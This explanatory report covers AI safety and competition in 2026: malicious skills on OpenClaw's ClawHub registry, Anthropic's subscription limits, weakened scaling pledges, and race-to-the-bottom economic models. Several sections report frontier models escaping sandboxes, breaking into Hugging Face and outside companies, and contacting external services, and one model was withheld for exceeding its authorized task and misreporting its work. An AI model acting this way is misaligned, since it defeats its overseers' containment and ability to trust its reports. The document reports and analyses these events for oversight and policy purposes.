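Steinberger made the first commit (recorded change to the code) on November 25, 2025. Willison (2026) noted that the project had 196,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by February 15, 2026. It had about 388,000 by late August, and GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) calls it the fastest-growing project in the site's history. Stars work like bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use.

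### Malicious skills

A skill can use whatever access the agent has, so a malicious one could copy private data, run commands or send messages in the owner's name. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, ClawHub at first had no automated scanning, no way to prove who had published a skill, and no checks on the other software a skill relied on.

The security company Koi (2026) examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. The Hacker News (2026) reported the results in February. By February 16, the registry had passed 10,700 skills and Koi's count of malicious ones had more than doubled to 824, although their share of the registry had fallen.

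Several other groups examined the registry. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites an estimate by Bitdefender, and TechInformed reports a scan by Snyk. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) covers a larger collection, using the platform's own safety labels.

| Who examined the skills | Number examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, first count | 2,857 | 341 malicious (12%) |
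| Koi, February 16 | Over 10,700 | 824 malicious (under 8%) |
| Bitdefender, cited by Unit 42 | Not stated | About 17% malicious |
| Snyk, cited by TechInformed | 3,984 | 283 with critical flaws that exposed credentials (7%) |
| *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* | 26,502 | Over 30% labeled suspicious or malicious |

Snyk's figure includes skills whose authors may just have been careless, and "suspicious" is a much weaker label than "malicious". Koi's first count is the most useful because it covered the whole registry and a researcher validated every finding, although Koi also sells protection against this kind of threat. These figures cover the skills on offer and don't measure how many users were harmed.

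### The fixes

OpenClaw began scanning skills in early February, about eleven weeks after the first commit. *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 2026) reported the change on February 9. VirusTotal checks files for known threats and uses a language model to summarize what each skill's code does. ClawHub automatically approves a skill if the verdict is benign, adds a warning if it is suspicious, and blocks downloads if it is malicious. VirusTotal rescans every active skill daily.

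OpenClaw admitted in its announcement that this was "not a silver bullet", because harmful instructions in ordinary language may not resemble any known virus. It also appointed a security adviser, Jamieson O'Reilly, and promised an audit of all its code.

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested how well the registry's three scanners worked. Two reviewers labeled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. The researchers weighted the results to represent a pool of 276 skills whose files they could match exactly. VirusTotal caught about 25% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, a scanner that analyzes code without running it caught 22%, and one based on a language model caught 61%. The reviewers would have flagged 24% of the skills that all three scanners passed.

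These results come from a small pool of skills archived in March. The reviewers flagged risks to privacy and money as well as malware, which probably explains part of VirusTotal's low score. Still, a clean scan doesn't prove that a skill is safe, as OpenClaw itself warns.

Human reviewers would struggle to keep up with new skills on ClawHub. The registry grew from 33,399 skills in March to 65,175 in June, a net gain of about 350 a day. At a hypothetical rate of 15 minutes per skill, or 32 skills a day per reviewer, ClawHub would need eleven reviewers working every day just to check new skills. The load eased as new listings fell sharply by May.

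Checking the most popular skills first would help less on ClawHub than on a model marketplace, where a few dozen models handle nearly all the traffic, because ClawHub's downloads are spread more widely. The top tenth of its skills, about 6,500, received only 47% of downloads. Users do little checking themselves, at least in public, since 78% of skills had no stars or comments. Outsiders also lost some evidence when ClawHub's public archive of skill files and the text of users' comments went offline during the study.

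OpenClaw's own code also had vulnerabilities. TechRadar cites a Kaspersky audit from early 2026 that found 512, eight of them critical. Researchers found one critical flaw in more than 17,500 installations exposed to the internet before the project patched it.

The maintainers told GitHub that users complained when the project tightened restrictions on the agent's workspace, but that looser restrictions could lead to security incidents. This is the clearest sign in OpenClaw's case that safety gave way to convenience, but the pressure came from users, and the maintainers did not mention a faster rival. The project released OpenClaw 2.0 with a simpler installation at the end of August, according to TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026). The easier setup may attract more people who can't judge the risks themselves.

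### Why a few agents can slow everyone down

OpenClaw needs a model to run, and many users connected it to a Claude subscription. A flat monthly price works if most subscribers use Claude for a few hours and then stop, but an agent can keep sending requests all day and night.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a service has 100 subscribers. Ninety-five use one unit of computing capacity a month, while the other five run agents that use 50 units each. Those five subscribers take

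$$\frac{5 \times 50}{5 \times 50 + 95 \times 1} = \frac{250}{345} \approx 72\%$$

of all the capacity used. If the company had planned for 100 units and kept another 20 spare, it could meet only about 35% of the demand. Sharing the shortfall evenly would leave an ordinary subscriber with about a third of the usual service.

The company would also lose money. If each subscriber pays $20 and a unit costs $10 to supply, the company takes in $2,000 a month but would have to spend $3,450 to serve everyone fully. A limit of five units per person would solve both problems. Demand would fall to 120 units, which the company can supply for $1,200, and 95 of the 100 subscribers would never reach the limit.

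An agent that works at three in the morning may use chips that would otherwise sit idle, so limiting agents at busy hours might remove most of the strain. But outside agents can cost more to serve for the same work. According to VentureBeat (2026), Anthropic designed its own tools to reuse text that Claude has already processed, and tools such as OpenClaw often failed to do this.

### How Anthropic responded

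Anthropic had this problem before OpenClaw existed. In July 2025 it announced weekly limits for subscribers, saying some people were running Claude Code around the clock. One of them had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan", according to an Anthropic post that Willison (2025) quotes. The company expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

VentureBeat reported that most subscribers to the top plan could expect 240 to 480 hours of Sonnet 4 each week and 24 to 40 hours of the more powerful Opus 4. A week has 168 hours, so the Sonnet limit would normally affect only people running several sessions at once, but a single continuous Opus session would reach its limit within two days. Developers objected, although Anthropic said most users would not notice a difference.

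Anthropic went further on April 4, 2026, when it stopped letting subscribers use their plan's allowance for OpenClaw and other outside agent tools. They could still use Claude with these tools if they paid for that usage separately. In an email quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), the company said the tools put "an outsized strain on our systems".

Some users faced costs up to 50 times higher, according to The Next Web (2026). Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* reports that the same assistant would now cost its author, a self-described demanding user, $25 to $50 a day. That is at least $750 a month, compared with $200 for Anthropic's most expensive individual plan at the time. Steinberger accused Anthropic of betraying open-source developers.

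In May Anthropic announced a compromise: subscribers would get a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200 for automated use, including outside agents. Once they had spent it, they would pay the normal usage price. Many developers saw this as another cut. Theo Browne, a popular programmer and YouTuber, said it would reduce usage through some outside tools by a factor of 25, and another developer said he was becoming more optimistic about OpenAI.

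Anthropic paused the plan on June 15, the day it was due to begin. According to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) and OpenClaw's documentation, outside apps still draw on subscribers' ordinary limits. The April exclusion therefore no longer applied. An update in October added credits for some plans but did not change which limits outside apps draw on.

### Cost, safety and competition

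Cost is the best-supported motive for the April exclusion. Anthropic was short of chips, and VentureBeat reports that some subscribers used hundreds or thousands of dollars' worth of computing beyond what they paid. The weekly limits Anthropic set in 2025 also applied to its own Claude Code, which makes it less likely that the company invented the capacity problem to hurt OpenClaw.

There is little evidence that Anthropic acted for safety reasons. It had good reason to worry about an agent with weak security, but its published explanations are about capacity. It also still let people run OpenClaw on Claude at a higher price, which would do little to protect them from a malicious skill. The higher price may have reduced the number of people exposed, but only as a side effect.

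Competition may have influenced how Anthropic wrote the rule. The company sells its own agents, and in the April email it told customers that it was prioritizing its core products. A rule based only on cost could have charged more for any inefficient tool, whoever made it. Anthropic instead excluded outside tools as a group, including any that used its chips efficiently. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) observed that the change gave the company tighter control over pricing. Anthropic could reasonably reply that it can't easily measure or improve the efficiency of software it doesn't control. The exclusion also came seven weeks after Steinberger agreed to join OpenAI, but the timing alone is weak evidence of a competitive motive.

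The heavy agents demonstrably reduced the service available to others. A surge in agent use could in principle also leave fewer chips for safety work, but there is no evidence that this happened.

### Whether larger companies followed OpenClaw

OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026, while researchers were still counting malicious skills. Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and that OpenAI would continue to support it. Altman wrote that Steinberger would work on personal agents and predicted that these would "quickly become core to our product offerings", according to a copy of Altman's post on Campfyre.

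That shows OpenAI was eager to sell such agents, probably in part because OpenClaw was popular. It does not show that OpenAI shortened a test or removed a safeguard to do so. *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026) quotes Steinberger's explanation of why he took the job. He wanted to build an agent that his mother could use, and he wrote that this would require "a lot more thought on how to do it safely". That suggests some caution, though he may have written it partly to justify his decision.

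Anthropic loosened its terms on price and capacity after developers objected. Subscribers could again run OpenClaw on a flat-price plan, but there is no sign that Anthropic weakened Claude's safeguards to allow it.

A smaller company quickly imitated OpenClaw and advertised security as a reason to choose its version. Kris Marszalek, who had paid $70 million for the web address ai.com, promoted what he called an "easy-to-use and secure implementation of OpenClaw" during the Super Bowl. When Willison visited the site in February, he could only reserve a username.

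## Slowing down alone: dropped pledges and the pauses of 2026

OpenClaw was already popular when its maintainers began to secure it. A frontier developer can try to avoid this by promising not to train or release a model until its safeguards are ready. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026, partly because of competition. Later that year Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down anyway, although nothing obliged their rivals to do the same.

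### Promises that depend on rivals

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Neither passage mentions rivals, but Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't follow similar rules.

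Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic will keep its filters against help with chemical and biological weapons whatever others do. The policy also recommends stricter safeguards for more capable models, but the July 2026 revision says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

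Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait for strong safeguards "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or nearly has one, has contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's work on AI has probably helped double the pace of progress.

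Neither promise applies to a close race with one careless competitor. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors and thinks each has a 90% chance of having strong safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that all four do is about 66% ($0.9^4$), which is not strong evidence that they all do. Anthropic revised the policy in April to add that it might pause in other circumstances too, and now says it would "strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to its judgment at the time.

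Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change, and some have little to do with rivals. Its tests had become hard to interpret. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial might have settled the question, but such trials take so long that stronger models arrive before the results. A single company might also be unable to build the safeguards for future models. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cited, the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, is "currently not possible". Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped.

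The policy's main argument is that if one developer pauses while others go ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research on the best models. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

This comes closer to displacement than most of the earlier cases, because a company gave up a safety commitment and named competition as a reason. But the policy says the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". No particular rival's release prompted the change, and Anthropic kept the safeguards it was already using. It gave up a promise about future models in anticipation of a worsening race. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi treats the change as a matter of trust, since other people had relied on the old commitments.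 The change could also spread to other companies. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 that had adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first one.

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made its own rules depend on what its rivals do. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first confirm that the release has happened, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

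Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 40% (these figures are invented). Misusers can go to the rival, so OpenAI might conclude that weakening its safeguards would add little harm. The clause would then let it stop as few as, say, 50%. Two companies that both followed this rule could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's. But one company without such a rule could lower the standard for everyone else.

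Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. Still, it is narrower than Anthropic's revision in one respect, because OpenAI can use it only after a rival has released something dangerous. OpenAI does not appear to have published a later version of the framework, although it said in August 2026 that it would revise it. In its posts on its pauses that August and September, OpenAI describes stricter safeguards and does not invoke the clause.

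### What the companies held back

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced their refusals because it expected a sandbox, a closed computing environment, to contain the models. But they used a software flaw to reach the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI said the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model.

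OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each job before letting it resume. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, which had played no part in the attack, had reached Critical, the highest risk level in its Preparedness Framework. It paused some of the work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking concerns.

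OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the fullest account of the August pauses. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release. In this stage of training, models practice tasks and get rewards for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. That run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which also confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra a few days later.

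The next escape happened on September 20. By then OpenAI was training its models on a stored copy of the web, but one of them exploited a mistake in the system that looks up internet addresses and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused its frontier training again. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) quotes the company as saying it used the time to have teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to break out of virtual machines, the software compartments meant to hold them. OpenAI fixed what they found and resumed training on October 1, after a pause of 11 days according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

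OpenAI also decided in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which the Wall Street Journal reported was planned for October. The company said the model fell short at staying within its authorized task and at telling users what it had done. It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers therefore waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new Astra, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out.

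Anthropic disclosed on August 31 that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted external tests of its models' hacking ability. A month earlier it had revealed the break-ins during Irregular's tests.

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable.

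| When in 2026 | Company | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 20 | OpenAI | Staff access to a model built for long tasks | New kinds of failure during internal use |
| From July | OpenAI | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Hugging Face attack |
| Two weeks, disclosed August 18 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability |
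| Until August 28 | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability |
| Several weeks, disclosed August 31 | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Security and alignment work |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Frontier training | A model's escape to the internet |
| From October | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on staying within its task |
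| At least six weeks, disclosed November 30 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Security and alignment work |
| 14 days per model, announced November 30 | Anthropic | Use of new frontier models in capability research | First step toward a speed limit on AI that improves itself |

### Forced or chosen

OpenAI had little choice about stopping in July and September. Its containment had just failed, and if it had carried on with the same systems, the next escape would have been much harder to excuse. Anthropic probably had little choice about its August pause either, given the break-ins it had just disclosed.

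Test results and internal use prompted some of OpenAI's other decisions, including the slowdown of Astra, before the models concerned had harmed anyone outside the company. The Preparedness Framework had said since April 2025 that a model at the Critical level needs adequate safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI had therefore committed in writing to holding such a model back, and it held Astra back in August, before it was certain that Astra had reached that level. But OpenAI was also repairing the same research systems after the Hugging Face attack, and the two-week pause served both purposes, so nobody can tell how long it would have paused for Astra alone. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on August 18 it still described that update as future work.

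Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was also a choice, though partly a commercial one, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and reports its work badly is a poor product as well as a dangerous one.

A smaller pause came earlier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, describes how staff using a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI cut off access and built new tests based on those failures. Since this was done by July 20, the pause probably began before the public knew about the Hugging Face attack. It affected only limited use inside the company, so OpenAI presumably gave up little.

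Anthropic's pretraining delay is the clearest case of a pause chosen in advance. Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one had prompted it. He had publicly called for slower development in September, after a summer in which Anthropic's models had broken into real companies, so doing nothing would have looked inconsistent. In a response to Amodei's essay, thezvi argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term disadvantages and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice in ways outsiders can't easily see.

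Both companies now call what they are doing "pacing", which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the word for both its training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra, which makes an emergency stop sound planned. The distinction matters because an emergency stop is little help in predicting what a company will do when nothing has gone wrong.

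### What the pauses cost

OpenAI's August post mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no dollar figure. Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the Hugging Face attack had probably used $4 million to $15 million of compute. OpenAI's research and development compute cost nearly $14 million a day in 2024, so even the higher estimate equals about one day's spending at that rate. The estimates leave out the engineers' time and the value of the training that did not happen.

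The safeguards that followed may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. The company now monitors what its strongest models do during any reinforcement learning or evaluation that involves tools, and it estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. If inference sets the speed of a run and OpenAI has no spare chips, each ten-week run would take twelve weeks, a delay as long as the August pause. The actual slowdown should be smaller, because training also involves other work and OpenAI can buy more chips.

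OpenAI continued working on products for customers throughout the August pause, according to Fortune, so it kept its main source of income. It didn't estimate lost revenue or users in either of its detailed posts, on August 18 and September 1. Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had delayed its stock market listing until the following year. The valuation suggests that investors had not lost confidence. The year's incidents may have contributed to the delay, but Bloomberg doesn't link the two.

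The same posts don't cover what happened to the idle chips. OpenAI could have used them to serve customers, which would have recovered some of the cost. Some may instead have gone to security. Business Standard reports that OpenAI used a vast amount of computing power to have agents attack its own systems, and the company says it has since reserved substantial compute to do this continuously. When OpenAI moved its paused Astra work into more secure environments in August, it moved safety and alignment research first. Unlike the Superalignment team two years earlier, safety researchers had priority, at least for the secure machines.

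By OpenAI's own account, it stayed at the front despite the pauses. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI also set the model's basic token prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra. Companies choose which results to announce, so these are weak evidence of OpenAI's overall rank, and they don't show how far ahead it would have been without the pauses. Still, OpenAI would have struggled to find such results if it had fallen far behind.

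Outsiders can say even less about the cost to Anthropic. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. A delay in pretraining would take months to drive customers away, because they see nothing until the finished model is late.

### What six weeks is worth

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a lead lasts two to four months, six weeks uses up between a third and two-thirds of it. The typical lead on Epoch AI's index is seven weeks, so a six-week delay would use up most of it. The loss looks much smaller when measured in capability, since the index's top score rises by less than two points in six weeks.

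Starting pretraining late also need not delay the release by the same amount. Anthropic can use the time to prepare data, run small experiments and improve its existing models, and some of that work may make the later stages faster. If the data center or the chips were not going to be ready on time, the late start might not have delayed the release at all. There is no evidence that this happened, but Anthropic was short of compute in 2026 and was still expecting deliveries from SpaceX in December. Outsiders would need the original schedule to know how much of the six weeks Anthropic actually lost.

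The 14-day wait costs less than it seems to. Suppose a new model makes capability research $r$ times as fast as the previous model did. During the wait, researchers carry on with the old model, so they still make some progress. Once they switch, they are behind where they would have been by

$$d = 14\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right) \text{ days}.$$

If the new model makes research 20% faster, waiting two weeks for it delays the work by 2.3 days. If it doubles the speed, the delay is seven days, and however good the model is, the delay is always less than 14. The delays would add up if new models arrived more often. Researchers would be without the newest model for a sixth of the time if one arrived every 12 weeks, and for half the time if one arrived every four. The rule would therefore slow Anthropic most if AI began to improve itself quickly, which is the danger Amodei wants it to address. Anthropic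 would also be most tempted to drop the rule then. It calls the rule experimental, and the rule presumably takes effect when Anthropic itself judges that a model advances the frontier.

### Whether rivals used the time

A pause helps a rival only if the rival can use the time. The most obvious opportunity was OpenAI's 11-day stop in September, but 11 days is too short to train a frontier model, so a rival would have needed one nearly finished to benefit. OpenAI's posts on the August pauses do not mention any competitor gaining from them. OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra just before Anthropic's stock market debut looks like competition for attention. It can't have been a response to the pretraining delay, because Amodei announced the delay 13 days after the release.

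At least one rival moved toward caution. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Anthropic began restricting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy in October. The two companies may have influenced each other or independently drawn the same lesson from similar break-ins.

The same article reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had questioned whether the safety benefit of cutting AI data centers off from the internet justified the burden for a company acting alone. He argued that it would in effect require research teams to move into the data centers, in Iowa or elsewhere. OpenAI took the less drastic step of giving its models a stored copy of the web to practice on. Even so, a security engineer at the company had complained in September that people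 underestimated the difficulty, because thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which need access to many different tools.

### Affordable caution or cheap caution

The events of 2026 could mean that frontier companies can be more cautious than they had claimed. Anthropic said in February that it could not bind itself to slow down alone, but it did delay its next model alone in November. OpenAI interrupted its training twice, withheld a flagship model and then released a better one at a lower price. Both companies could still raise money. Anthropic also says it had already put safeguards against weapons misuse in place at reasonable cost, without waiting for anyone else.

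A pause may help a company hire the researchers it needs to make up the lost time, if Amodei is right about what attracts them. He writes that many people have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then tend to become more interested in the practice. Thezvi likes the idea but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety work, so other companies may overestimate how much it matters.

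However, the commitment Anthropic dropped in February was to stop for as long as its safeguards were inadequate, which might have meant years rather than six weeks if nobody could build them. A company can consistently say that it could remain competitive through a delay with a known end but not through an open-ended one. Amodei says something close to this when he calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but supports slowing it down. The pauses are therefore good evidence against the claim that any delay is ruinous, but they don't test Anthropic's argument about long delays.

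A less flattering interpretation is that the companies slowed down only once scandal had left them with little to lose by it. After the Hugging Face attack, carrying on as before would have damaged public trust in OpenAI and perhaps led to lawsuits or new regulation. Its main rival had similar break-ins to explain, so it was less likely to race ahead during the pause. Most of the long interruptions came after July, which fits this interpretation. OpenAI also restarted its frontier training within two weeks both times, though it held its largest run back for longer.

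But timing can't show whether scandal caused the pauses, because an incident can also reveal a safety problem. OpenAI learned in July that its sandboxes did not hold, which is a good reason to stop even if nobody outside ever finds out. Scandal explains the slowdown of Astra less well, since OpenAI acted on its own test results and an existing written rule, although the attack was still in the news. It explains the earlier pause of the model for long tasks least well, but that pause also required the least sacrifice.

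The evidence best supports a modest version of the first interpretation. A leading company can pause for several weeks without an obvious loss of position, at least when its closest rival is also under pressure to be careful. It is much less clear whether either company would do so in a year without incidents, or when it was behind. Anthropic's delay could become the better test. No incident forced it, and Amodei has said he would extend it if the security and alignment work needed more time. If a rival releases a stronger model before that work is finished, Anthropic will have to decide whether to keep waiting, which its policy will not require.

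## What economic models say about speed and safety

A company deciding whether to keep waiting has to guess what its rivals will do in the meantime. Economists study such decisions with models in which several firms choose between speed and safety, and each firm's best choice depends on what the others choose. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm could do better by changing only its own. Economists can use these models to work out when a firm would gain by cutting safety work, but not to measure how often AI companies do so.

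Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known early model of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice*. In this model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each improves its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* summarizes the result by saying that each team can rationally cut its safety work to win, despite a high risk of a disaster that leaves no winner. Telling the teams more about who is ahead can increase that risk. In 2019, Askell and colleagues asked when companies could avoid such a race. They thought cooperation was more likely if companies trust each other, if all of them gain a lot when everyone is careful and lose a lot when nobody is, and if no company risks much by being careful alone or gains much by cheating.

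### A small illustration

The following illustration shows the basic mechanism and is not taken from any paper. Each of $n$ firms has one unit of effort, and firm $i$ puts $s_i$ of it into speed and $1-s_i$ into safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of all the firms' speed. If it wins, its system fails with probability $s_i$. A working system earns the winner 1, and every other outcome earns a firm nothing. Firm $i$ therefore chooses $s_i$ to maximize

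$$\frac{s_i(1-s_i)}{S}, \qquad S = s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n.$$

Extra speed stops paying when the derivative is zero, which happens when $(1-2s_i)S = s_i(1-s_i)$. If all the firms choose the same speed $s$, then $S = ns$, the condition becomes $n(1-2s) = 1-s$, and

$$s = \frac{n-1}{2n-1}.$$

The risk that the winning system fails is therefore 33% with two firms, 40% with three and 44% with five, and it approaches 50% as more firms join. A single firm would have nobody to beat and would put almost everything into safety, since the model has no penalty for arriving late.

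Suppose two firms agree to put 0.1 into speed. Each has an even chance of winning with a system that works 90% of the time, so each has an expected payoff of 0.45. If one firm secretly raises its speed to 0.3, it wins 75% of the time and its expected payoff rises to 0.525, even though its system now fails 30% of the time. The careful firm's expected payoff halves to 0.225, which gives it a reason to speed up too. Once both have fully adjusted, each has an expected payoff of only 0.33.

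The risk grows with the number of firms because speeding up raises a firm's chance of winning proportionally more when the firm has a smaller share of the total speed. If one of two equal firms becomes 1% faster, its chance of winning rises by about 0.5% of its previous value. With five equal firms, it rises by about 0.8%. This assumes that the winner takes the whole prize and that speed decides who wins.

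### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a fuller model, in which firms compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do a wide range of mental work at or beyond human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of what the researchers call doom but slows the firm down. The winner gains a great deal if all goes well, but doom harms every firm, including those that lost the race or never joined it.

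In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, each firm puts a larger part of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to bring disaster. Firms expect to gain from AGI if the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though they expect to lose.

The illustration gives a similar result if every firm loses 1, the value of the prize, when a system fails. Each firm then has more reason to be careful, and the same derivation gives $s = (n-1)/(3n-1)$.

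| Firms | Failure risk if failure only forfeits the prize | Failure risk if failure also costs every firm 1 | What each firm then expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 40% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 44% | 29% | −0.14 |

With five firms, all of them would be better off if nobody built the system. But a firm that quit while the other four carried on at the same speed would expect to lose 0.29, twice as much as if it stayed, because it would still suffer if a rival's system failed and would have no chance of winning the prize. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some executives warn about catastrophe while spending billions on the technology, though they could also believe that their own company is safer than the rest.

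The result depends on the assumption that a disaster would also harm firms that stay out of the race. If a firm could protect itself by leaving, it would leave once it expected a loss, and the race would shrink.

In the illustration, fear of a shared disaster makes firms more careful because each can reduce the danger of its own system. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion from a model in which rivals choose when to move. It assumes that the first to reach AGI would dominate its rivals militarily, politically and economically. The shared catastrophe does not affect a firm's decision in this model because the firm faces the same disaster whoever moves first, so it can only gain by not being second. Whether shared danger restrains a company therefore depends partly on whether the company believes its own safety work reduces that danger.

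### More resources and other remedies

In the Chicago model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes disaster less likely once AGI arrives if the market is below the critical size, but more likely if the market is above it.

Adding time to the illustration suggests why. Suppose a firm with one unit of resources finishes at a rate of $s$ per period, a firm with ten units finishes ten times as fast at the same split, and all firms discount the future at a rate of 1 per period. Giving every firm ten units instead of one lowers the failure risk from 23.9% to 21.4% with two firms, leaves it at 25% with three, and raises it from 26.7% to 28.2% with five.

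Extra resources bring the end of the race closer, so each firm gives more weight now to what it expects from it. In a race between two firms, each expects a gain, so staying in the race becomes more valuable and each can hurry less and build more safely. With five firms, each expects a loss, which is now nearer, and only winning could make up for it, so they hurry more. The changes in risk are small here because the figures are invented, but the effect of extra resources switches from lowering risk to raising it at the point where the expected gain becomes a loss.

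This complicates proposals to make AI safer by limiting chips. A limit would delay AGI in every case, but if only a few firms were competing, it could also leave them with less for safety and make the eventual system more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and progress. That support might not reach safety work, since OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly went short of chips while the company's total supply grew. A regulator would also need to know whether the industry was above or below the critical size, which depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the firms would lose in one, and nobody can measure either well.

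Consolidation works more predictably in the model, because combining firms while keeping their total resources the same moves effort from speed to safety. Outside the model, it has drawbacks for customers, such as higher prices and less choice.

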